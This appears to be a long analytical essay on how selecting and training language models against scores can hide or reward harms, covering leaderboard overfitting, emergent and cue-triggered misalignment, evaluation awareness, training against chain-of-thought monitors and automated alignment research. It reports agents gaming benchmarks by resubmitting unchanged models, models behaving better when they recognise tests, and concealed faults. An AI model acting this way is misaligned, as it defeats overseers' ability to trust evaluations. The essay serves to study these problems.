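If raters dislike insults, models that insult people more will score lower. This correlation is negative, so choosing by score reduces insults even if nobody counts them. If a harm is unrelated to the score, picking the best-scoring of 100 candidates reduces it no more than picking one at random. If the harm makes answers look better, as the firm but wrong date did for the tenant's raters, it is a rewarded harm, and the selected model becomes more harmful on average as the number of candidates grows. With a correlation of 0.3 between harm and score, the best-scoring of 100 candidates is on average 0.75 standard deviations more harmful than a typical one, which would put it above about 77% of them.

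These are averages, and a single selection can easily have the opposite result. With a correlation of 0.3 and 100 candidates, about one winner in five is less harmful than the average candidate. But the effect can build up over development cycles. If each cycle starts from the last winner, and the new candidates vary around it as much as the old ones did, five rounds of choosing the top scorer of ten raise the harm by about 2.3 standard deviations.

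How much this matters depends on the size of a standard deviation in harmfulness. Ten saved versions from the same training run, for example, may be almost equally harmful, so the choice between them matters little. The calculation assumes that candidates differ independently and have not been trained on the test, and that the developer chooses by score alone. A developer who reads the winner's answers, or rejects candidates for other reasons, may do better than calculated.

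The assumption that errors follow a bell curve matters most. If a score is the sum of true quality and normally distributed error, picking the top scorer from a larger group still improves quality on average, though by less than it raises the score. This may not hold when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are much more common than on a bell curve. The top scorer may then be the candidate with the largest error.

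For example, suppose each candidate's score equals its true quality, except that each candidate has a 1% chance of having a loophole that adds ten standard deviations to its score and nothing to its quality. With ten candidates, usually none has the loophole, and the winner's quality averages 1.39 standard deviations above the mean. With a hundred candidates, there is a 63% chance that at least one has it, and the winner's quality averages only 1.09, so testing ten times as many models gives the developer a worse one on average. Most people would be suspicious of a score ten standard deviations above average, so a loophole is more dangerous when it produces a score that developers were hoping to see.

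### How reuse wears out a test

Scores also depend partly on luck. A test with a limited number of questions will happen to suit some models better than others of equal quality, and a developer who uses it repeatedly can end up selecting for that luck. The result is overfitting, in which a model does better on that test than on new questions of the same kind.

Luck is easiest to see when the candidates are all equally good. Suppose ten models each fail 5% of the time in real use, and the developer tests each on 100 scenarios. By chance, some will fail seven or eight scenarios and others only two or three. The best of the ten will fail about two on average, so a developer who picks that model will typically report a failure rate of about 2% for a model that fails 5% of the time.

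The problem can become much worse when people use earlier results to decide what to try next, which statisticians call adaptive analysis. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, demonstrated this with 20,000 randomly generated examples. Each had 10,000 measurements and a label that was in effect a coin toss, so no method's true accuracy could exceed 50%. They used half the examples for training and half as a held-out test, which they called the holdout.

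They then chose measurements in a way that many analysts would consider careful, keeping only those that seemed to go with the label in the training data and pointed the same way in the holdout. They combined the 500 strongest into a single predictor and checked it on the holdout. It was right more than 63% of the time on both sets of data, but no better than guessing on fresh data. Luck had made each measurement look only slightly better, but combining 500 lucky ones made the predictor look convincing. Because they had already used the holdout to choose the measurements, it was no longer a fair test of the predictor.

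Dwork and colleagues also devised a way to keep a holdout reliable through more tests. The analyst never sees the holdout and can only use a program to check whether a result from the training data also holds there. If the two sets of data agree closely, the program reports only that they agree. If they don't, it returns a figure with random noise added. The analyst therefore learns very little about the quirks of the holdout, and can safely run a great many checks as long as few of them expose overfitting. In the experiment with random labels, this method kept the reported accuracy close to the true 50%. In a second experiment, where 20 of the measurements carried a weak signal, the analyst could still build a good predictor.

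*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studies the same problem in competitions such as those on Kaggle, where teams submit predictions and see their scores on a public ranking. It describes how a competitor with no knowledge of the subject can submit many random sets of answers, keep those that score above 50%, and take a majority vote among them for each question. Each set kept agrees with the hidden answers used for the public score slightly more often than chance, so the vote agrees noticeably more often. In a trial with 12,000 answers, 4,000 of which determined the public score, the final submission did well on those 4,000 but no better than chance on the other 8,000.

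Under this attack, the error in an ordinary ranking can grow with the square root of the number of submissions, so a hundred times as many submissions can produce ten times the error. Blum and Hardt proposed a ranking, the Ladder, that shows a competitor a new score only if it beats their previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. This hides small lucky gains, so competitors can't build on them. Blum and Hardt proved an upper limit on the Ladder's error that grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 raises that limit by a quarter at most.

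The Ladder's protection weakens if one competitor opens many accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) showed that the amount of test data the Ladder needs to guarantee a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The same problem arises when an AI company submits many versions of a model under different names.

### Twenty-seven versions of one model

Meta did this on a large scale before it released its Llama 4 models in 2025. It used Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes determine each model's score, and companies advertise a high ranking. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta had 27 private versions on the main site before the release, and 16 more on the site's ranking for models that handle images. Google had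 10 on the main site. Companies could see the scores of their private versions and didn't have to publish all of them.

Publishing only the best score inflates it even if every version is equally good. To measure this, Singh and colleagues entered the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. It scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four models from other companies or groups ranked between the two entries. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which had done about equally well in their own tests. These scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete in the same ranking. They disclosed this, though, and Cohere had used the practice they criticised only for the experiment.

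LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the two scores for the identical model were within the normal margin of error. This is correct, but it doesn't refute the point about choosing the best score, because that practice favors scores that are too high by chance. The margins were roughly 20 points either way. If these are the usual 95% intervals, the standard error is about 10 points, and the best of 27 identical models would on average score about 20 points too high.

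The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation but reported it inconsistently, with a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena replied that the result depended on how much the researchers chose to let the simulated versions vary, and put the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. That gain would fit a standard error of about 5 points, half that of the experiment, as expected with more votes per model. Both estimates are therefore plausible for different numbers of votes, and a gain of 10 or 20 points is enough to move a model past several rivals.

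LMArena also argued that the inflation disappears as new visitors vote on the released model. This is true of the inflation that comes from luck, since new votes don't repeat the chance errors in the old ones. The site's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allows companies to test several versions in private, but the site marks a released model's score as preliminary until it has collected enough new votes.

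Fresh votes do not help if voters consistently like something harmful. If one of the 27 versions wins because it flatters people, new visitors will probably enjoy the flattery too, and its score will hold up. The operators say any substantial gain must come from a real improvement in the model, and that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. Their argument is fair only if "best" means the version visitors prefer.

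The largest effect in the study came from training on Chatbot Arena data. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on different mixtures of data and tested it on ArenaHard, a set of questions drawn from Chatbot Arena. The model won 23.5% of its comparisons when the mixture contained no Chatbot Arena data and 49.9% when such data made up 70% of it, though it improved little on other tasks. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as its judge, so the result may not carry over to human voters. It still suggests that training on the kind of questions a test contains can raise a score much more than picking the version that happens to score highest.

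### Image tests that survived years of reuse

A test can stay useful after years of reuse. Researchers have tuned image classifiers for years against CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled pictures, and ImageNet, a much larger one. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) built a new CIFAR-10 test set as similar as possible to the original. Accuracy fell by 4% to 10% for a broad range of models. Overfitting to the original test could explain such a drop, but the newer models, which had the most opportunity to benefit from reuse, lost less accuracy than the older ones.

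The follow-up, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), found the same for both collections. Accuracy fell on the new tests, but the models stayed in almost exactly the same order, and each percentage point gained on the old test corresponded to more than a point on the new one. If researchers had mostly been fitting the quirks of the old test, their gains should have been smaller on the new one. Accuracy more likely fell because the new pictures were slightly harder.

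The size of the tests probably helped. On 10,000 pictures, the measured accuracy of a classifier that is right 95% of the time has a standard error of only about 0.2 percentage points, so the top scorer among 100 equally good classifiers would score about half a point above its true accuracy. Blum and Hardt offer another explanation. Researchers who use a test only to see whether a new model clearly beats the previous best are in effect following the rules of the Ladder. Blum and Hardt also found little overfitting even under the ordinary rules in a real Kaggle contest with 1,785 valid submissions from 200 teams.

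This is good evidence that developers can reuse a large test for years without overfitting much to its particular items. A safety test with 100 hand-written scenarios is less robust to reuse, as the example of the ten equally good models showed. The image studies also collected their new pictures in the same way as the old ones, so they could detect only overfitting to particular pictures. New questions would not reveal a flaw that remains in the test, such as raters who never check quotations.

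### A simulation of deceptive beliefs

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) combines selection, inheritance and changing tests in a computer simulation. Each simulated model is a collection of "beliefs", and each belief is a pair of numbers, one for its true value to the world and one for how good it looks on a test. The simulation uses no text, neural networks or training data.

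A belief counts as deceptive if its true value is negative but it looks good on the test. In the simplest version, the two numbers follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. Before any selection, the expected share of deceptive beliefs is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π

With no correlation between true value and test result, 25% of beliefs are harmful but look good, because a quarter of random pairs have a negative true value and a positive test result. The share falls to 16.7% with ρ = 0.5 and to 10.2% with ρ = 0.8, so about one belief in ten is still harmful but good-looking even when the test tracks true value closely.

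Selection then acts on the collections. Each question in the test activates some of a model's beliefs, and the model's score depends on how good those beliefs look. Models with higher scores are more likely to have successors, which inherit their beliefs. When ρ was 0, the share of deceptive beliefs rose from the expected 25% to about 35% because selection removed beliefs that looked bad, whether or not they were harmful. The average true value stayed close to zero, as the arithmetic for a correlation of zero predicts. When ρ was 1, there were no deceptive beliefs, and the average true value rose to about 0.4.

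Eicher then drew beliefs from three clusters: benign, neutral and deceptive. The benign and deceptive clusters had the same average test score, but the benign cluster had positive true value and the deceptive cluster negative. When the deceptive cluster supplied 10% of the beliefs, the final share of deceptive beliefs was 31.8%. These figures don't show that deception tripled, because they use different definitions. The 10% counts only beliefs from the deceptive cluster, while the 31.8% counts every belief with negative value and a good appearance, including some from the neutral and benign clusters. The starting share on that wider definition must have been higher than 10%. Some rise is also built into the set-up, since the test penalises dull neutral beliefs and scores the average deceptive belief as highly as the average benign one.

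Adding mutation, which replaces some inherited beliefs at random, gave selection more variation to act on. Under the strongest selection, the average test score rose from about 0.70 to 0.96, but the true value did not rise. With mutation, the true value was slightly lower under strong selection than under weak selection.

The simulation also compared ways of changing the test against a baseline that kept it fixed. Rewriting the questions to target common deceptive beliefs did not help on its own, and true value fell by 0.060. Making the test track true value more closely over time reduced the deceptive share by 0.044, or about four percentage points, but also lowered test scores. Covering more of the possible beliefs made no significant difference to the scores. Combining new questions, a test that tracked true value better, and mutation worked best, reducing the deceptive share by 0.087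 and raising true value by 0.122.

Eicher concludes that the combination significantly improved all three measures, but the reported results show no significant change in one of them, test scores. The paper also did not try the changes in pairs. Better tracking of true value was the only change that clearly reduced deception when used alone, so it may account for much of the benefit, with mutation supplying better beliefs for the improved test to select.

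## Does training away a visible fault remove its cause?

The beliefs in Eicher's simulation are good or bad in every situation, but a language model can behave well in one setting and badly in another. If a developer penalises lies in customer-service chats and the lies stop, the model may have become more honest in general, or only in those chats. Its scores look the same in both cases until someone tests it elsewhere. Several research groups have trained a fault away and then looked for it under conditions that the training did not cover.

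### Ten faults and a withheld benchmark

The best evidence that training can remove a fault comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner that Anthropic published in August 2026. A team of five AI agents, running on the company's Claude Opus 4.8 model, worked on each of ten faults in small open models. An agent read the research literature, wrote a training method and used it to train a model for about half an hour. A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks, and the agents used the scores to plan their next attempts. They repeated this cycle for up to 48 hours. The agents never saw the test questions, and a monitoring model rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model's answers.

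The score for each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the training closed:

share closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

If a model answered honestly 40% of the time before training and 88% afterwards, the training closed 80% of the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share across benchmarks. That mean is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement, so a method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero, although an ordinary average would give it 60%.

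| Fault | What the tests counted | Gap closed | Size of larger model also tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for what the user wants | 96% | 2× |
| Deception | Stating a known falsehood under pressure | 82% | 4.5× |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in a document or tool output | 79% | 2× |
| Jailbreaks | Answering a harmful request that someone has disguised | 67% | 1.8× |
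| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape the text | 60% | 2× |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information improperly | 57% | 3.7× |
| Power seeking | Taking covert or harmful actions for needless advantage | 41% | 4.7× |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a supplied source does not support | 40% | 2.7× |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | 39% | 2× |
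| Sycophancy | Abandoning the truth to agree with the user | 26% | 2× |

The agents were trying to improve their scores on particular benchmarks, so the gains might not have carried over to others. Chen and colleagues tested the leading method for each fault on a second benchmark that the agents had not encountered, and the retrained models beat the original on all ten. The new benchmark for prompt injection required the model to use tools, which made it quite different from the text exercises the agents had worked on. The new benchmark for power seeking was less distinct, since it used different games from the same collection. The gains also held when the researchers used the methods to train larger models, up to 4.7 times the size.

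The last check used Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents a scenario and talks to the model under test for several turns. A judge then rates the tested model's worst behavior from 1 (safe) to 10. Nobody had used Petri scores to choose methods. The trained models did better than the originals for almost every fault and length of conversation.

The size of the improvement varied greatly. On prompt injection, the winning method lowered the audit score from 8.7 to 2.1, 86% of the way to the best possible score. On deception, it lowered the score only from 7.5 to 5.7, or 28% of the way, although the same method had closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks. A method from the middle of the deception ranking did about as well in the audit as the winner, so the later benchmark gains may not have reduced deception any further. The audit counts the worst moment in a conversation, which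 makes it a harsher test than a benchmark, and the two scales aren't strictly comparable. Still, a developer who saw only the benchmarks would think most of the deception was gone, when much of it remained under more varied pressure.

One of the agents' methods for reducing deception shows how training can target a fault's cause. The small model had learned that Canberra is the capital of Australia, but if a document claimed it was Sydney and the user asked for a continuation, the model continued as if Sydney were the capital. Training it to disregard added text would have fixed this, but would also have made it disregard legitimate instructions. The agent instead built pairs of passages that differed only in whether a planted statement was true, and trained the model to continue the true one and correct the false one. A model can't do well on such pairs by always contradicting or always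 agreeing.

The fixes may have had harmful side effects that the study could not detect. Scores for following detailed instructions fell for all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. These methods passed the check on general ability because it could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues say that the check rules out a collapse but does not show that ability is unchanged.

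### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, usually within a working day. On deception, according to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap over several runs, while the human proposals closed an average of 20%.

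The agents' average includes only the best method from each run, while the human average includes every proposal. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one. More importantly, the researchers had to submit an idea without trying it, whereas the agents tested roughly 150 methods per fault and saw a score after each. A researcher whose idea damaged the model's general abilities scored zero and had no chance to adjust it. Picking the highest of 150 noisy scores also overstates how good that method is, as it did for the model that looked best among ten equally good ones. Chen and colleagues acknowledge all this and do not treat the result as a direct comparison. It shows that many attempts with feedback beat one careful guess, and human researchers might also have done better with the same feedback.

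Some agents tried to exploit the noise. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of these the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. One such attempt reached the top three for its fault, but none became a reported result.

### From small models to a production model

Developers need fixes that work on the models they sell, which are far larger than those in the main experiment. In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet could write training data but not invent new methods. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score with only about 2,400 examples, while the released Opus 4.8 had closed 72%. But Sonnet was optimising for the Petri audit, so the audit was no longer an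 independent check. Anthropic's full training also has to deal with many problems besides these ten.

An earlier study, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), had less success at this step. In its experiment, a weak model taught a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising systems smarter than themselves. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as it would have with correct answers. Two researchers spent a week on existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. Their best method also worked on mathematics (0.94) and partly on coding (0.47), but their second-best method made coding worse.

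When Anthropic tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, attribute this to the way they drew out the larger model's judgements, which gave the method too weak a signal. They also say the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents worked with. The method that scored 0.97 on the small models may never have had a production trial. Anthropic's announcement describes the method it tried as the agents' most effective, but the technical report identifies it as one that scored 0.78.

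The April study was about teaching in general and did not try to remove a fault, but it shows that a method can pass a withheld test on small models and still have no measurable effect on a large one. In August, Chen and colleagues found gains on larger models, though most of those models were only two to five times the original size.

### Why good behaviour might spread

Training on a few thousand examples could plausibly change behaviour in situations that none of them mention. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an explanation. A model that has learned to predict human writing has also learned to imitate many kinds of character, because predicting what a liar or a doctor will say next requires some representation of liars and doctors. Later training picks out and refines one character, the helpful assistant that users talk to. On this account, each training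 example is evidence about what that character is like, so training on an answer should make the assistant more like the sort of person who would give it, in general.

The theory offers an explanation of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to many other kinds. After researchers fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user, the models praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. Someone who secretly plants security holes is more likely than most to be malicious, so the training made the assistant more like a malicious person. When the user requests in the training data openly ask for insecure code, the same answers suggest only that the assistant follows instructions, and the wider misbehaviour mostly does not appear. Marks and colleagues compare the two cases to praising a child for bullying and praising a child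 for playing a bully in a school play.

Good behaviour should spread for the same reason. If a model learns to correct false statements about capitals and currencies, the best explanation of its answers may be that the assistant is honest, and an honest assistant would also refuse to lie about a product. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding descriptions of well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining text made the finished assistant behave better, and adding descriptions of badly behaved ones made it behave worse. Other researchers found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. They could increase or reduce emergent misalignment by adjusting this pattern.

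The theory also predicts that some fixes will backfire, because a fix that looks like concealment could make a model more inclined to conceal things. Suppose a company wants its assistant to keep its instructions confidential. Training it to say that it has no instructions would teach it to lie, and the lying might spread to other situations. The company could avoid this by training it to say that it can't discuss its instructions.

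Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the theory explains, and whether something with its own aims might lie behind the character. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher quoted in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, points to another limit. Suppose that in all the world's books, everyone who promised to be honest then immediately lied. Training a model to promise honesty would then make it lie. Training one good behaviour would therefore encourage others only where human writing already connects them, and that writing may be a poor guide to systems much more capable than people.

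### Fixes that fail when the prompt changes

A character can also depend on the setting. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of preventing or curing emergent misalignment. The treated models gave almost no bad answers on the standard test, eight open questions such as how to make money quickly. The researchers then asked the same kinds of question with a cue from the harmful training data. For models trained on insecure code, for example, the cue was an instruction to format the answer as a Python program.

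| Training | Model | Bad answers, ordinary questions | Bad answers, with a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code mixed with harmless chat | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code mixed with harmless chat | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 20% poisonous fish recipes mixed with safe recipes | GPT-4o | 0% | up to 8.7% on the questions reported |
| Insecure code that users had requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |
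| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.41% |

The fish recipes show how hard it would be to guess the cue. The model had learned to put poison only in fish dishes. It gave no harmful answers when asked what to do when bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were harmful when the question was about a fishing trip. A tester who did not know about the recipes would have no reason to ask about fishing.

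Dubiński and colleagues emphasise that each fix left some of the fault behind, but the amounts differ widely. When they mixed harmless chats with the insecure code, more than a fifth of answers were still bad when the coding cue was present. When they trained on the harmless chats afterwards, the figure was 0.41%. As a rough comparison, models trained on 90% insecure code gave bad answers 25% of the time to the same questions with the same cue. The later training therefore seems to have removed nearly all of the fault, including the part that ordinary questions would not have revealed.

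It is also unclear how much of the remaining misbehaviour the fixes hid. Models trained on insecure code alone already gave bad answers more often in a coding context, at 65% compared with 20%. Most of the fixes may have removed the general tendency and left the part tied to code. The standard questions would mislead a developer equally in either case, but if the fixes only left part of the fault behind, they did not make that part worse.

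In one experiment, an attempted fix hid a fault and made it stronger. Researchers trained GPT-4.1 on innocent-looking biographical answers that together matched Adolf Hitler, along with a large amount of ordinary data. When a question used a particular format, the model took on Hitler's identity in 31% of replies. The researchers then tried inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training to account for the odd behaviour, in this case "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the retrained models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler when tested without that instruction, but they did so almost every time with it. Some did so even when told never to adopt unexpected characters. The result varied a lot between training runs, and a different instruction worked much better.

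These were short fine-tuning runs on artificial data. Dubiński and colleagues also summarise a more realistic study, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking*, which Anthropic published in November 2025. The researchers started with models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning and had become misaligned more broadly. They then applied ordinary safety training, using human preferences about chat-style conversations. Misbehaviour disappeared from chat-style tests, which resembled the safety training, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent.

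The Anthropic researchers had more success with inoculation prompting, which reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%, and the company has begun using it to train Claude. Dubiński and colleagues suggest it did better there because Anthropic's models trained on their own answers, including the reasoning that led to them. In experiments by Dubiński's team, both features helped, but neither eliminated the problem. When GPT-4.1 learned to give false trivia answers from its own output instead of another model's, bad answers to unrelated questions fell from 21.6% to 11.6% with the training instruction present. When DeepSeek-V3.1 learned from answers that included reasoning, such answers fell from 18.4% to 3.1%.

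### A method that reduces one fault and increases another

A fix can also reduce the fault a developer is watching while strengthening a different one. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute studied methods that train a model to agree with itself, for example by sampling several answers and training on the one it is most confident about. Such methods are cheap because nobody has to supply correct answers. The researchers deliberately gave each of several open models, ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters (a measure of size), one of four faults, then applied seven consistency methods.

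The table gives results for the five methods that train on text the model has produced, and for one that works on the model's internal activity. That method takes two versions of a question, one with a misleading cue, and trains the model to process both the same way.

| Fault | Runs in which text-based methods reduced it | Average change with the internal method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −55.2 points |
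| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.2 points |
| Relying on misleading patterns in data | 50% | +9.5 points |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +18.8 points |

Africa and Mani think the difference depends on how consistent a fault is. Training a model to be more consistent strengthens whatever it already does most reliably. Their sycophantic models nearly always used the same formula of agreement and praise, so the training reinforced it. The reward-hacking models tried many different tricks, and the training tended to remove them. In other experiments, the same kind of training reduced sycophancy in ordinary models, whose usual answers were not sycophantic.

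The reduction in some faults seems to come mostly from retraining on new text, while the rise in sycophancy comes from choosing and revising answers. When the researchers trained each model on a single answer it had written, without choosing among several, reward hacking still fell by 7.1 points and sycophancy did not rise. Choosing the most confident answer raised sycophancy by 4.2 points, and having the model revise its own draft raised it by 7.8. Using a separate reward model to choose the answers also reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment but raised sycophancy.

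The results may not apply directly to commercial assistants. All the faults were artificial, and although sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the raw Llama models, it hardly changed in the versions already trained on human preferences. The paper also gives too little attention to a rise in compliance with harmful requests. A developer checking only for reward hacking would have missed this rise and judged the training a success. Before consistency training, the models almost never complied with such requests on a standard test, scoring 0.003 on average. Afterwards the average was 0.113, and the score had risen in 489 of 494 runs.

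### Prejudice that depends on wording

In an older example, a 2024 *Nature* paper by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues compared what language models wrote about African Americans when the text named the group with how they judged people whose dialect only suggested it. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) summarises the findings by saying that the models were fairly positive when race was explicit but still judged speakers of the dialect harshly. The gap was especially wide in newer models trained on human feedback, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Raters can easily spot a racist statement, but to notice prejudice against a dialect they would have to compare the model's judgements of many similar texts.

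Newer models still show the prejudice against dialect. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations in the United States, Europe and China. All 19 rated texts in African American Vernacular English as less professional in tone and their writers as less educated and less employable, although the difference in employability ratings was statistically significant in only 14.

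The contrast between open and hidden prejudice is less well established. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that naming the dialect made bias worse, contrary to earlier work. This may be because the researchers named the dialect but deliberately avoided naming a racial group, and developers have probably trained models more heavily on how to talk about race than about dialects. Hofmann's results also don't show that feedback training created the hidden prejudice. The models probably learned it from the pretraining text, and feedback training then removed only the open statements.

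### When a model recognises the test

A better test score can also come from evaluation awareness. Suppose a model misbehaves in 12.5% of the situations it takes to be real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20% of a developer's tests, it will fail 10% of all the tests. If retraining makes it better at spotting tests, so that it recognises 92%, it will fail only 1%. The developer sees a tenfold improvement, but the model behaves the same in real use as it did before.

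Models can learn to behave differently during tests even without demonstrations of that behaviour. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model on documents stating that it adds certain notes to its code only during evaluations. The model then began adding these notes when it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated. The notes were harmless, but a model might in principle learn to behave better during tests in the same way, from articles about AI systems that do this.

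In their work on larger models and the early version of Opus 4.8, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that increased evaluation awareness, which makes greater awareness a less likely explanation of those gains. But developers have to measure awareness too, often by looking for signs of it in what a model writes, and a model may react to a test without mentioning it. OpenAI also found that some of its models respected warnings more often in real use than in tests. A score from a test that the model recognises is unreliable, but it doesn't always make the model look better than it is.

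### Which proxies should developers train on?

If training on a measure can either remove a fault or hide it, developers have to decide which measures to train on and which to keep for checking. The calculation in the original example supports holding good tests back, but a developer who trained on none of the measures would have no way to improve the model.

Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of language models, argues that all training uses some proxy for what developers want. By convention, developers train freely on a model's outputs, avoid training on its written reasoning, and mostly ignore its internal activity. Nanda sees no fundamental reason for this convention. Some properties may be easier to specify in terms of internal activity, such as whether a model behaved well only because it detected that it was being watched. Whether training on internal activity is safe depends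 on facts that nobody has yet established.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz says developers should train only on a model's output and never on whatever they use to find out how the model produced it, because they will need that tool most when something has gone wrong. Wentworth goes further and objects even to training on people's ratings of outputs. There is some evidence for the danger they describe, since penalising the bad reasoning a model writes down can make such reasoning less visible without stopping the behaviour.

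*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (CoT is short for chain of thought) takes a middle position. It argues that training on proxies has worked fairly well so far, because current models are helpful and honest in most contexts, and that developers should probably use more proxies, provided these are strong and varied and developers keep some others out of training. It also acknowledges exceptions, citing a list by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who says that current models oversell incomplete work, play down problems in it and make their failures less obvious. A hurried judge would miss these faults, which suggests that training on proxies has worked best where the judges could see what they were judging. This is close to what Wentworth would predict.

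Mowshowitz accepts training on outputs, and the post accepts that a proxy is much more useful for checking when developers have not trained on it. The remaining dispute is over how to divide a limited supply of good measures between training and checking, and the experiments so far offer only partial guidance.

### What seems to decide the outcome

The number and variety of tests matter. Chen and colleagues repeated part of their study with agents that had only one benchmark to improve. On prompt injection, the winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2% on a second, and it made the model worse on a third. Three teams working on jailbreaks, each with a different benchmark, all improved their own scores but on average barely changed scores on the other benchmarks. Part of the problem was that a model can do well on many such tests by refusing everything. One method,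 which failed the researchers' checks, left a model answering only 6% of harmless requests. When agents had three to five different benchmarks and a score that fell to zero if any one of them failed to improve, a real change in behaviour was more often the easiest way to do well.

Training that covers many kinds of situation also helps, though this may matter less for a shallow fault. In Dubiński's experiment, 10,000 ordinary chats removed almost all of the misbehaviour that insecure code had caused, even in a coding context that the chats were not designed to cover. In Anthropic's experiment, chat-style training left much more misbehaviour in agentic tasks. The studies differ in too many ways to support a firm conclusion, but one obvious difference is how the models acquired their faults. The first had briefly imitated bad examples, while the second had learned to cheat because reinforcement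 learning rewarded it.

A fault may also return if other parts of training keep rewarding it. Byrnes expects that a system that keeps learning from results will gradually lose the good character its developers gave it early on, because each later update serves whatever goal the system is learning to achieve. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* replies that developers can continue the character training alongside the rest, much as people keep their values while learning new skills. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic estimated in early 2024 that there was a 20% to 25% chance of catastrophic problems from training systems for results on long real-world tasks, and two years later his view of that risk had hardly changed. More ordinary faults can return too. Reward models often prefer standard English to African American English, according to *Dialect vs Demographics*, so a developer who trains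 a model to judge both fairly may undo the work by using such a reward model in the next stage. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their fixes would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

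## Do human and automated graders reward harms they fail to notice?

In most of these experiments, the researchers had a score that got worse when the fault did. Developers get no such warning when graders prefer the harmful output, because training then makes the harm more common while the score improves. Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) explains why this could happen often. Someone who wants a voter, Bob, to support a candidate, Alice, can try different arguments and keep using the ones that win votes. Someone who wants to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants can't learn by trial and error, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good. Bob's own opinion isn't a reliable test either, since a slanted case for Alice may leave him feeling better informed than a fair one.

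Christiano's other examples are that it is easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, and easier to make people feel certain than to teach them something. He expects machine learning to widen this gap, because it can try a vast number of strategies and keep whatever improves the measurement. *Some thoughts on risks from narrow non agentic AI* objects that pursuing easily measured goals works only where people judge success by a metric. It argues that where success depends on actual results, an organisation whose staff are right only in easily measured ways will lose to its competitors. This is a fair limit on Christiano's argument, but the developer of a chatbot that gives marriage advice may see the user's rating and never learn what happened to the marriage.

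A harm can spread unnoticed in this way only if graders prefer the harmful output, training on their preferences makes such output more common, and the developer misses the change. Evidence for one of these conditions is not evidence for the others.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared models before and after training on two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote code for a difficult problem. The code counted as correct only if it passed all of the benchmark's tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

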